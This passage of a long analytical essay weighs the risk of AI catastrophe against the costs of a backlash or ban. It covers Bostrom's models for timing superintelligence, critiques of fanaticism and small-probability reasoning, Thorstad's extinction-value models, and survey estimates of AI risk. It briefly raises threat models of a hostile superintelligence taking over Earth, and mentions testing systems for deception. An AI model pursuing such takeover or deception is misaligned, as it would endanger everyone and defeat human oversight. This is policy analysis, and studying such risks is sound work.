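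This is a good answer to anyone who predicts collapse within a few decades. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom, who is concerned with what humanity would never reach. Heninger accepts that his evidence comes mostly from halts of about 50 years, so it helps in thinking about a century but tells us little about a millennium. For a longtermist, it matters most whether people could build something close to the best possible future without superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that they couldn't. If they could settle other planets and grow rich and wise more slowly by other means, even a permanent ban would lose much less than extinction would.

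For people alive now, slow progress is a different matter, because most of them would be dead before it got very far.

### What people now alive stand to lose

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom deliberately takes this narrower view, counting only the interests of existing people, and asks when superintelligence should arrive to give them the longest and best lives. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for little gain. Bostrom compares it to heart surgery on a patient who may die on the operating table but will die of the disease without the operation. Similarly, he points out, about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence.

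His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, and someone who faced that risk for ever would live 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

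(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The general version allows for a change in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *q*₀ are the yearly risk of death and the quality of a year of life before a successful launch, and *m*₁ and *q*₁ are their values after it. If life after the launch were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 98.6%.

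The break-even risk is lower if superintelligence does less for people, or if they care less about distant years. Bostrom calculates that it falls to 33% if superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life. In the paper's main discounting case, each year of life counts for 3% less than the year before. Under his formula, the 40 years are then worth about 18 years at full value and the 1,400 about 33, so the break-even risk drops from 97% to 44%. That is still far above most researchers' estimates of the risk.

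On this view, a permanent ban would be a catastrophe for people alive today. Even with a 10% risk of killing everyone, the launch would give the average person an expected 1,260 years of life, while a ban would leave them 40. A temporary ban could be nearly as bad. The median person alive is a little over 30, so roughly half of the people now living would die before a 50-year ban ended.

### When the model says to wait

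A patient may do better to postpone an operation while surgeons improve, and Bostrom's second model allows for this. It assumes that safety work lowers the risk by a constant fraction each year. Waiting a little longer then pays as long as it removes more risk than it costs in lives, counting only the deaths of people who would have survived the launch. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

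where *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which it falls. Take a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. With the death rates above, the expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.130 / 0.0243, or 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives about 0.67 years, or eight months.

The waiting times in this table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the formula.

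| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Highest risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

In the model, a short wait is best when safety work goes quickly. When it goes very slowly, waiting does little to reduce the risk, so the best choice is to launch even at a very high risk, because people would otherwise die of old age. The longest waits are best when safety work goes at a speed between these two. Discounting later years can change the result a great deal. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the model favors launching at once if later years count in full, but waiting 29 years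 if each counts for 3% less than the last. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again.

One assumption makes many of these waits too short. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 remaining years. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. Using 0.8% raises the wait in the worked example from eight months to about 11 years, though it would be slightly less in practice because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. The 97% break-even doesn't change, because it depends only on how long people have left on average. The model is therefore a much stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a ten-year delay.

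A third model supports the paper's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Bostrom supposes that safety researchers can study only weaker systems until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is built, and can then probe the real system, adjust it and use it to help with their work. He assumes that safety progress is then very fast for some weeks or months, fast for about a year, and slower after that. A pause therefore adds the most safety if it begins when the system is ready but not yet in wide use, and the best pause in the model usually lasts between a few months and a few years. If the work before that point can also be sped up, doing so is often best. In one scenario where AGI would otherwise be five years away, the best launch date for one level of starting risk is after 1.3 years.

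This result depends heavily on the assumption that safety work goes fastest at that moment. That is a reasonable guess, since engineers usually learn more from a machine than from a description of one, but nobody has measured it. In a further version that includes tests, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, so the tests catch terrible systems but often miss merely dangerous ones. They still improve the outcome, because the decision to launch can depend on their results. Bostrom notes that this only works if the people in charge are willing to act on what they learn. A company that launches regardless of the results would not benefit, and neither would a public that rejects AI regardless of them.

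The best date also varies from person to person. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Medical progress without AI would favor a later date. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now. Heninger's prediction therefore matters somewhat even to people who care only about the living, because a ban would do the living less harm if other sciences flourished under it.

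### Good pauses and bad ones

Bostrom doesn't think his models amount to a policy, because nobody can directly set the date when superintelligence arrives. Efforts to pause AI can go wrong in many ways. A pause that comes too early may look pointless, leaving people less willing to pause again when it would help. One that exempts national security may push the work into the military, where fewer outsiders can see it. Vague rules can slow useful products without reducing the real dangers. A pause might also last until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, when nobody could govern them.

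The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. If the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom prefers this kind, though he thinks the leader is currently only a few months ahead. A government moratorium can last longer and is harder to end. A strictly enforced international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because no country would be left where development could continue. He sees some hope in a more limited deal, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

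Bostrom also thinks that officials who halt AI for practical reasons are less likely to keep the halt too long than a political movement that has made the very idea of superintelligence shameful. This is his clearest statement of how a backlash differs from caution, and it is plausible. A regulator who stops a system because it failed a test knows what would justify restarting it, while a politician who won an election by denouncing AI has no such test and would have to explain to voters why AI was no longer wrong. But Bostrom offers no evidence that movements behave this way, and he doesn't estimate how likely a permanent ban is.

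### What the living might not agree to

The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that few people have influenced his thinking about AI more than Bostrom, but that Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shocked him. His first complaint is that the paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom says he has set them aside for later work, and the paper's forum version opens with a warning that any final judgement would have to take them into account. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which an author advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for how people use the paper, because Bostrom chose to publish the half of the analysis that favours haste and may never get to the other half.

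The charge that Bostrom left out future people for tactical reasons is hard to prove, but for a longtermist the omission changes the answer completely. Futurism reports that when Steven Levy of *Wired* pointed out to Bostrom that extinction also means nobody else is ever born, Bostrom replied that he was asking a different question, about what would be best for people who already exist.

Häggström also doubts that the model describes what existing people want. He thinks most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would respond with disbelief rather than with 95%, 20% or even 1%. He has no survey to support this, but it sounds right. If so, most people value a very long life far less than the simple model implies. Someone who would refuse a 20% risk of death for 1,400 years of life must value those years at less than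 1.25 times the 40 they already have, whereas in the simple model they are worth 35 times as much. Bostrom includes a version in which extra years are worth progressively less, using a figure from health economics, but the adjustment is far too small to explain such a refusal.

People may be confused about what they would want, and many might change their minds if doctors could offer them another healthy century. Häggström accepts that overriding people's wishes for their own good is sometimes right, but not when it may kill all of them. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never discusses consent.

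If a well-informed majority of people now alive refused the gamble, it would be odd to count their refusal as a loss to them. The existing-people argument against a ban is therefore strongest if the public is misinformed, or if a fearful majority is deciding for old and ill people who would gladly take the risk.

### Which mistake is likelier?

The people who most want to stop AI mostly agree with Bostrom that never building it would be terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue for a global ban, are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote in 2022 that MIRI's leaders would regard never building AGI as the worst catastrophe in history, one that would lose nearly all of the future's value. But in remarks to Bostrom's readers, collected in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Bensinger said he thinks underreaction is still far more likely than overreaction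 and would do far more harm.

His reasons depend on separating a permanent ban from a long delay. He thinks the two worst outcomes are rushing into superintelligence and dying, and never building it at all. An overcautious society that takes much too long falls between the two, and he calls this a realistic way for things to go moderately badly. When people ask him to sketch a future in which humanity survives, he usually includes some overreaction, because a plausible success would include mistakes. On this view, a strong backlash might be a sign that the world had avoided something worse.

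Mowshowitz mostly sides with Bensinger. He puts the chance of a permanent halt above 1%, but below 10% even if AGI isn't very hard to build and civilisation avoids other disasters for a few decades. He doubts that any culture stays fixed for as long as philosophers imagine. He would also rather never build AGI than build it at the risk he currently sees, although he would build it if the risk were low enough. His threshold is somewhere above 2% and far below 50%. He suspects that the real disagreement with Bostrom is about how hard it is to stop AI. A little more public concern is no danger if stopping AI takes an enormous amount of it, but might be if a modest increase could set off a runaway backlash.

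Suppose that never building AI would be as bad as extinction, which is close to what MIRI's leaders say. A campaign that frightened the public would then be worth running if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than it raised the chance of a permanent ban. A funder could think extinction four times as likely as a permanent ban and still oppose the campaign, if it did little to stop dangerous systems and a lot to make AI taboo. Bostrom is worried about how much a campaign would change each risk, while Bensinger's reply is mostly about how large the risks are now, so they disagree less directly than it seems.

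The AI safety communicator Rob Miles, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks the comparison is too simple. He expects society to underreact and overreact at once, taking dramatic measures that don't help much and lacking the will for simple ones that would. A country could keep hospitals from using a diagnostic tool while its companies trained ever more powerful systems without inspection. It would lose some of the benefits that Bostrom wants for the living and gain little of the safety that Bensinger wants. A funder who feared that outcome would have little reason to try to raise or lower public worry overall. The money would be better spent working out which systems a halt should cover and writing the conditions for ending it into the law.

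## The case against letting small probabilities outweigh likely harm

The case for preventing extinction and Bostrom's fear of a permanent ban both rest on multiplying a probability that nobody has measured by a loss too large to picture, so that the product outweighs any ordinary harm. Many people distrust this reasoning and would rather help a patient who goes undiagnosed because her hospital refuses to use AI, or a job applicant whom a faulty system rejected, than spend the money on preventing a disaster that may never come.

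They can defend that preference on any of three independent grounds. Some philosophers hold that a sensible person ignores very small chances, whatever is at stake. Others accept multiplying the probability by the stakes but deny that the stakes are astronomical, since humanity may not last long even if it survives AI. More practical critics say that the probabilities are guesswork.

### A mugger with no weapon

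In a dialogue that Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with more money. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what the wallet holds. Pascal's expected return is now twice what he would give up. If he lowers his estimate to one in a trillion, the mugger can offer two trillion times the wallet's contents. Unless Pascal's estimate falls as fast as the offers grow, a large enough offer will make handing over the wallet the choice with the higher expected value.

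Honest charities can raise the same problem. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay on utilitarian ethics, compares a charity that saves one person for certain with a gamble that has a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. The gamble ranks higher because it saves ten people in expectation, but choosing it almost certainly means that one person dies and no one is saved. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save a life with malaria bednets or fund research into computers that might run blissful minds for ever in the distant future. With enough minds at stake, expected value would favour the research even if the donation had only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the difference.

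Philosophers call this implication fanaticism. Wilkinson defines a theory as fanatical if it implies that, for any certain gain and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of a large enough gain is better. Bostrom's claim that "even the slightest effect" on the odds of a long future outweighs any effect on its timing looks fanatical in this sense. A critic can reply that if the reasoning behind an AI safety grant also implies that Pascal should give his wallet to a mugger who promises a vast but very unlikely reward, the reasoning is flawed.

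The oldest remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The French naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, because he thought no such man worried about that risk. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), with a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

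These thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, a $10 million safety grant has a one in 10 million chance of averting catastrophe. Buffon would ignore that chance because it is a thousandth of his threshold, but Monton would not, because it is 200 million times his.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a better reason for discounting small probabilities than a numerical cutoff alone. It argues that evidence is often too coarse to fix the probability of a very unlikely outcome, and that it can then be reasonable to round the probability down to zero. This argument suits AI safety grants, whose effects are too small for anyone to observe. A one in a million risk of an asteroid strike might not be rounded down, because telescope surveys can support such a figure. Rethink Priorities lists objections to its own proposal,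 including that improbable events are sometimes the most important ones to consider when making a decision.

### What goes wrong with a threshold

A simple rule of ignoring probabilities below some threshold fails because people can describe the same outcome coarsely or finely. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone. It might do so in 2031 with an engineered virus, in 2034 through the power grid, or in any of thousands of other ways, each with a probability below 1 in 10,000. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, someone who considers each possibility separately will ignore the entire 5% risk.

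*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) repairs this with a version called tail discounting. It counts an outcome as extreme if the chance of one at least that good, or at least that bad, is below the threshold. The discounter compares options by their normal outcomes and uses the extreme ones only to break ties. The thousands of AI scenarios now stay in the calculation, because together they make up a 5% chance of something at least that bad.

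But the repaired rule still has odd results near the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a slightly smaller chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a slightly larger chance of creating one. The rule also still allows long shots. Someone who refuses any gamble at odds of 1 in 10,001 would give up a certain and very large benefit for a 1 in 9,999 chance of a big enough prize.

Discounting small probabilities can also make a choice depend on people whom nobody here can affect. Suppose one rescue scheme has a two in a billion chance of saving 1,000 people, and a bigger scheme has a chance just under 1 in 10,000 of saving a million. The bigger scheme is obviously better. Now add 1,000 strangers on a distant planet who will survive, whichever scheme we choose, if the lucky event that would make the bigger scheme work happens. If we pick the small scheme, the chance that at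 least 1,000 people survive, counting the strangers, is just over 1 in 10,000. If we pick the bigger one, the chance that anyone survives stays just under 1 in 10,000. A discounter who ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 and counts everyone must therefore switch to the small scheme. Wilkinson makes a similar argument with events in ancient Egypt. The discounter could count only people she can affect, but Beckstead and Thomas point to published objections to that rule too.

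Rejecting fanaticism is difficult for a more general reason, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a story about a devil who visits a dying man. The devil offers to swap one certain year of happy life for a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then offers a hundred years if the man accepts a further 0.1% cut in the probability, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and he dies that night. To avoid this, he must at some point refuse a vastly larger prize because it is slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas call that timidity, and they call taking every trade recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

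In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel argues that even then, any method discounters use to decide which small chances to keep will either produce fanatical verdicts of its own or lead to circular preferences.

Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the more plausible position, and he doubts the intuition against it because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. If people don't respond to the difference between those rates, they have little reason to trust their intuitions about a probability of 1 in 10²⁶.

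Recklessness also has strange implications. Imagine a game in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and the game saves 2 people if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible results adds one life to the expected total (½ × 2, then ¼ × 4), so the expected total is infinite. A reckless player would therefore give up any prize she won, however large, for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has this problem with some game, even if the theory doesn't use expected value.

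They also show, with a few modest assumptions, that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. A thoroughly fanatical foundation would therefore have no special reason to fund AI safety. It would look for chances of infinite benefit, so it would have more reason to fund the research into everlasting computers than a plan to protect a billion years of civilisation.

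Christian Tarsney, according to a forum summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, thinks that people who dislike fanaticism should adopt a middle position he calls permissivism, on which taking the long shot is rationally permitted but not required. A funder could then choose either the bednets or the research without making a mistake. Permissivism has the fewest embarrassing consequences of these views, but it is also the least helpful to a funder because it doesn't determine which grant to make.

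A strict rule against acting on small probabilities is hard to defend, but it is also hard to justify confidence in an argument that depends on them. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, points out that most rules strict enough to exclude ordinary longtermist projects would also exclude fastening a seatbelt or voting. He adds that it would be naive to say that reducing extinction risk should come before everything else even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

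### If the future is short

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected value reasoning and counts future people as much as present ones. But he argues in *High risk, low reward* that preventing extinction may be worth much less than Bostrom thinks, especially if the risk of extinction is high.

Suppose that each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

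*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% a century, but nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by *f* × *r*. Getting through it secures this century and the chance of all the later ones, which together are worth *v*/*r*. The project's value is therefore

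(*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*

The value of halving this century's risk does not depend on how large the risk is. Halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points and protects a future worth five centuries, while halving a 2% risk removes one point and protects a future worth fifty, so both are worth half a century. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life.

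On these terms, preventing a decade of social disruption could do as much good as $1 billion of safety work. If a worldwide backlash made one decade 10% worse, through delayed medicines, lost income and political conflict, the loss would be 1% of *v*, because a decade is a tenth of a century. Cutting this century's risk of extinction by a hundredth is also worth 1% of *v*, and Greaves and MacAskill expect $1 billion of safety work to achieve that cut.

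A $10 million safety grant has a hundredth of the money, so it would be worth 0.01% of *v*. A rival grant would match that if it had a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the bad decade. If safety money now achieves only a thirtieth as much because the field has grown, a 1 in 3,000 chance would be enough. With a billion-year future and the same allowance for growth, the rival grant needed about a one in three chance of preventing a ten-year delay to all human progress.

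More generous assumptions help the longtermist less than one might expect. Suppose value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth *fv*/*r*, where *v* is the value of this century and *r* is the risk per century. If the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth gains half the value of this century. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5 times the value of this century. Without growth, even a project that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would gain only five-ninths of this century's value. In all these models except the basic one, where the level of risk makes no difference, a higher risk makes the same proportional cut worth less. Yet people who think extinction is likely often take that as a reason to make preventing it the top priority.

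In a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad argues that three common errors inflate the leading estimates of what such work achieves, and that correcting them might threaten the case for it.

### If the danger passes

The model assumes that the risk never falls. Many longtermists think that humanity is in a *time of perils*, a dangerous period that will end once people learn to manage their new technologies. If that period lasts *N* centuries including this one, and the future after it is worth *S*, then the project's value in Thorstad's model is

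*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*

The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous period and is always less than *v*. The part after it covers the safe future, which counts only if the project prevents a catastrophe this century and humanity then survives the remaining *N* − 1 dangerous centuries without help. The table, from *High risk, low reward*, shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

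| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Work to prevent catastrophe is very valuable only if the period of danger is short and the safety that follows is nearly complete. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

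Under the most favourable assumptions, Bostrom's conclusion holds in full. If the danger lasts only for this century and the later risk is one in 10 million per century, the same cut is worth about 200,000 centuries. No backlash that people eventually reverse could outweigh that. In this case, a higher risk now also makes the work more valuable, as most people would expect.

Thorstad examines the usual reasons for expecting the danger to pass and finds them weak. One is that humanity might grow wiser, for instance by acting more as a single body. But some countries already hold more than a twentieth of the world's people, so uniting all of humanity would give their governments at most twenty times as much reason to care about extinction, and the argument requires a far larger change. Another is that richer societies might spend more on safety. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model they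 do, and the risk eventually falls towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the people most worried about extinction usually blame technology, which could keep getting more dangerous. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which they have rarely done.

Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but the people most worried about extinction consider natural disasters a small part of the danger. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and the risk from natural causes at one in 10,000. A hostile superintelligence that could take over the Earth could probably take over a Mars colony without much difficulty.

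These replies leave out the reason that matters most here. A well-controlled superintelligence might itself end the dangerous period by preventing wars, pandemics and the building of rival systems. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote but considers it too large a subject for the paper. It is far from certain, and a system that powerful would bring its own dangers, but someone who gives it a 1% chance should still count 1% of the 200,000 centuries, which is 2,000. A 1% chance is also a hundred times Buffon's threshold, so a discounter can't ignore it. Thorstad's model shows how much of the longtermist case depends on lasting safety, but it can't make a backlash comparable with extinction for anyone who thinks AI has a modest chance of bringing that safety about.

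### Where the estimates come from

In autumn 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Michael Jordan and the science writer Philip Ball all called estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe unfounded. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting fires, and an engineer can test how often a valve fails. There are no past takeovers by superintelligence to count, and no tested theory predicts how often they would happen. The estimates are opinions, and they vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks it is effectively zero.

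The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). Each participant received one of three versions of a question about extinction. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked only about such outcomes resulting from people's inability to control AI, and the third only about the next 100 years. The first version drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The later survey that Okaz reported had a median of 10%, which suggests that researchers have become more worried, although differences in wording could also account for some of the change.

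The answer depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that put an adapted version of the same question to people who had come to an event on the subject. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%.

According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated), forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average in March 2026, with AI responsible for about three of the five percentage points. AI accounts for about ten of the nearly 17 points in Ord's one-in-six estimate. Ord's figure is one careful person's judgement, while the Metaculus figure combines the judgements of many people, some of whom have good records on other questions. But nobody could score their forecast on this question if humanity went extinct.

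Leaders of AI laboratories have also said that they are worried. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", but it didn't include a probability. At an Axios event in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things would go very badly at 25%. He was speaking on stage and didn't define that outcome, so his figure isn't comparable with the survey answers. Laboratory leaders see systems before the public does, which is a reason to listen to them. But commercial motives could lead them to overstate or understate the risk, since a company may want its product to sound powerful and may also want customers to feel safe.

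Expertise doesn't settle the matter either. Field found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent people may be unable to control. Some low estimates of the risk may therefore come from people who have never encountered the arguments. But people who find the arguments convincing are more likely to study them, so agreement among safety specialists is weaker evidence than it looks.

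The critics are right that none of this gives a reliable figure, but an unreliable estimate of 5% isn't evidence that the risk is zero. A funder who spends nothing on catastrophic risk is also acting on an estimate, and it has no better basis. Doubt about the 5% figure lowers it only in proportion. Someone who thinks there's a nine in ten chance that the surveyed researchers are wrong and the true risk is nil should still act on a risk of 0.5%, a tenth of the original estimate.

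Doubt about whether safety grants will help is a stronger objection, because a grant can also do harm. If a grant has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is only 2% of what a sure success would bring. A slightly more pessimistic estimate could make the expected benefit negative. The critics' complaint about missing evidence is therefore strongest against claims about what the money will achieve.

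AlgorithmWatch's preference for governing the AI models that already exist makes most sense as an answer to this problem. If a hiring system rejects qualified applicants, an auditor can count them, change the system and count again. Funders can learn from the results of work on present harms, so later grants can be better than earlier ones. Much safety research can't provide that feedback, though tests of whether today's systems deceive their users come close. The same standard also rules out part of the case against the backlash. A campaigner can measure how many patients refuse an AI diagnosis, but there is no more evidence for Bostrom's permanent ban than for the catastrophe.

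### The risk and the chance of averting it

People who put catastrophe first often object to the phrase "low probability", and their objection is reasonable given the surveyed researchers' figures. A 5% chance is 500 times Buffon's threshold. Airlines would ground any aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing, and no one would call that decision a case of Pascal's mugging.

Their critics answer that a donor's money changes that risk only slightly. Suppose the risk is 5%, $1 billion of work cuts it by a hundredth, and smaller sums cut it in proportion.

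| Event | Chance | Would Buffon ignore it? | Would Monton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | 1 in 20 | No | No |
| $1 billion of safety work averts it | 1 in 2,000 | No | No |
| A $10 million grant averts it | 1 in 200,000 | Yes | No |
| A $100 donation averts it | 1 in 20 billion | Yes | No |

Buffon's rule gives the absurd result of approving the $1 billion programme while rejecting each of the hundred grants that make it up. A threshold has to apply to somebody's action, but the theory doesn't specify whether the actor is one donor, one foundation or everyone who works on the problem. Greaves and MacAskill accept that a dislike of tiny probabilities might defeat their argument for an individual but not for a whole society. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she argues that longtermism holds even if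 people discount small probabilities.

Seatbelts are the usual comparison. The chance that a seatbelt saves someone's life on a particular drive is minute, but people wear one anyway. Greaves and MacAskill infer that acting on such odds is ordinary good sense. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, disagrees because the relevant odds over a lifetime of driving are about 1 in 100, and a sensible person sets one policy for all those drives. Wearing a seatbelt therefore doesn't show that anyone should make large sacrifices for a single one in a million chance. Like the lifelong driver, a foundation that expects to make a hundred grants can reasonably consider the combined odds of 1 in 2,000. Someone who gives $100 once can do so only by thinking of all donors as one.

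But treating the grants as a single programme can mislead a funder who has to choose between them and something else. If other donors will pay for the $1 billion programme anyway, its success isn't a benefit of the next grant. To rank grants, the funder should compare the small probability that the next grant makes the difference with the equally small probability for the alternative. Rounding that probability down to zero would be a mistake, because a hundred such grants would add up to a chance nobody would ignore. Using it needn't lead to fanaticism either. A 1 in 200,000 chance of saving the 8 billion people now alive is worth 40,000 lives in expectation, without counting future generations, though whether the grant really has that chance is still a guess.

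Efforts to address a likely harm can also be unlikely to succeed. The backlash is already happening, so its probability is close to one, but the chance that a $10 million campaign reverses a national ban may be very small. Someone who rejects every project with a small chance of success would have to reject that campaign as well as the safety research. They could still fund projects like the one that helps a hospital show its patients how well a diagnostic tool performs, which will probably do some good, though not a great deal.

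## The case that public opposition is a judgement to heed, not a harm to prevent

A project that shows patients how well a diagnostic tool performs is based on the assumption that those who refuse it would change their minds if they knew more. Many defenders of the opposition to AI reject that assumption, because they think people have often understood the technology and turned it down over who gains, who loses and who decides. If they are right, a funder who counts public hostility as a harm has assumed that the objections are mistaken without examining them. A strike also reduces output, but judging whether it was a harm requires asking whether the workers' complaints were justified.

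### Getting the public on board

Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told CNBC that treating public hostility to AI as a public relations problem would be "tremendously misguided". She said that improving public sentiment would take more than asking "Can we convince you to get on board?", in remarks that appear in AI Now Institute's *Tech backlash reaches fever pitch*. Paul Argenti, a corporate reputation expert at Dartmouth College, defends the public relations approach in Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026), predicting that the first AI company to understand corporate communication will win.

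Branch (2026) blames the backlash on what the companies did, rather than how they described it. They trained their systems on people's books, music and art without permission, told workers that their jobs were at risk, and spent years treating regulation as a threat. Even Amodei, who runs one of these companies, doubts that advertising will help. In a passage Willison (2026) quotes, he calls the problem a crisis of trust in companies, governments and the tech industry, with causes that go back decades.

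Older surveys fit Branch's explanation somewhat better than Amodei's. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman notes that Americans were enthusiastic about computers in 1999, and that in 2015 71% of them thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. Distrust of the industry therefore seems fairly recent, and it isn't a reflex against anything new. But the surveys can't show that the companies' conduct caused the change, because news coverage also changed.

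In a May 2026 *Guardian* essay, the writer and organiser Astra Taylor and her co-author Saul Levin present the fight over data centres as a fight about democracy as well as technology. In an interview, Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, Taylor says that a factory used to bring a town jobs in return for its pollution, but a data centre brings 100 at best, so residents ask, "What are we getting out of these?" She says that nobody consulted the public about AI and that ordinary people cannot reach the president directly, but they can block a data centre. She calls data centres chokepoints and argues that "you need to have leverage to have any kind of democratic control". Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) likewise treats a moratorium as a means of forcing public control over AI rather than as the goal.

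Taylor claims both that data centres are a bad bargain and that the public should decide whether to accept them. These claims need separate defences, since a town could be wrong about the bargain and still be entitled to refuse it.

### How a fear can spread whether or not it is true

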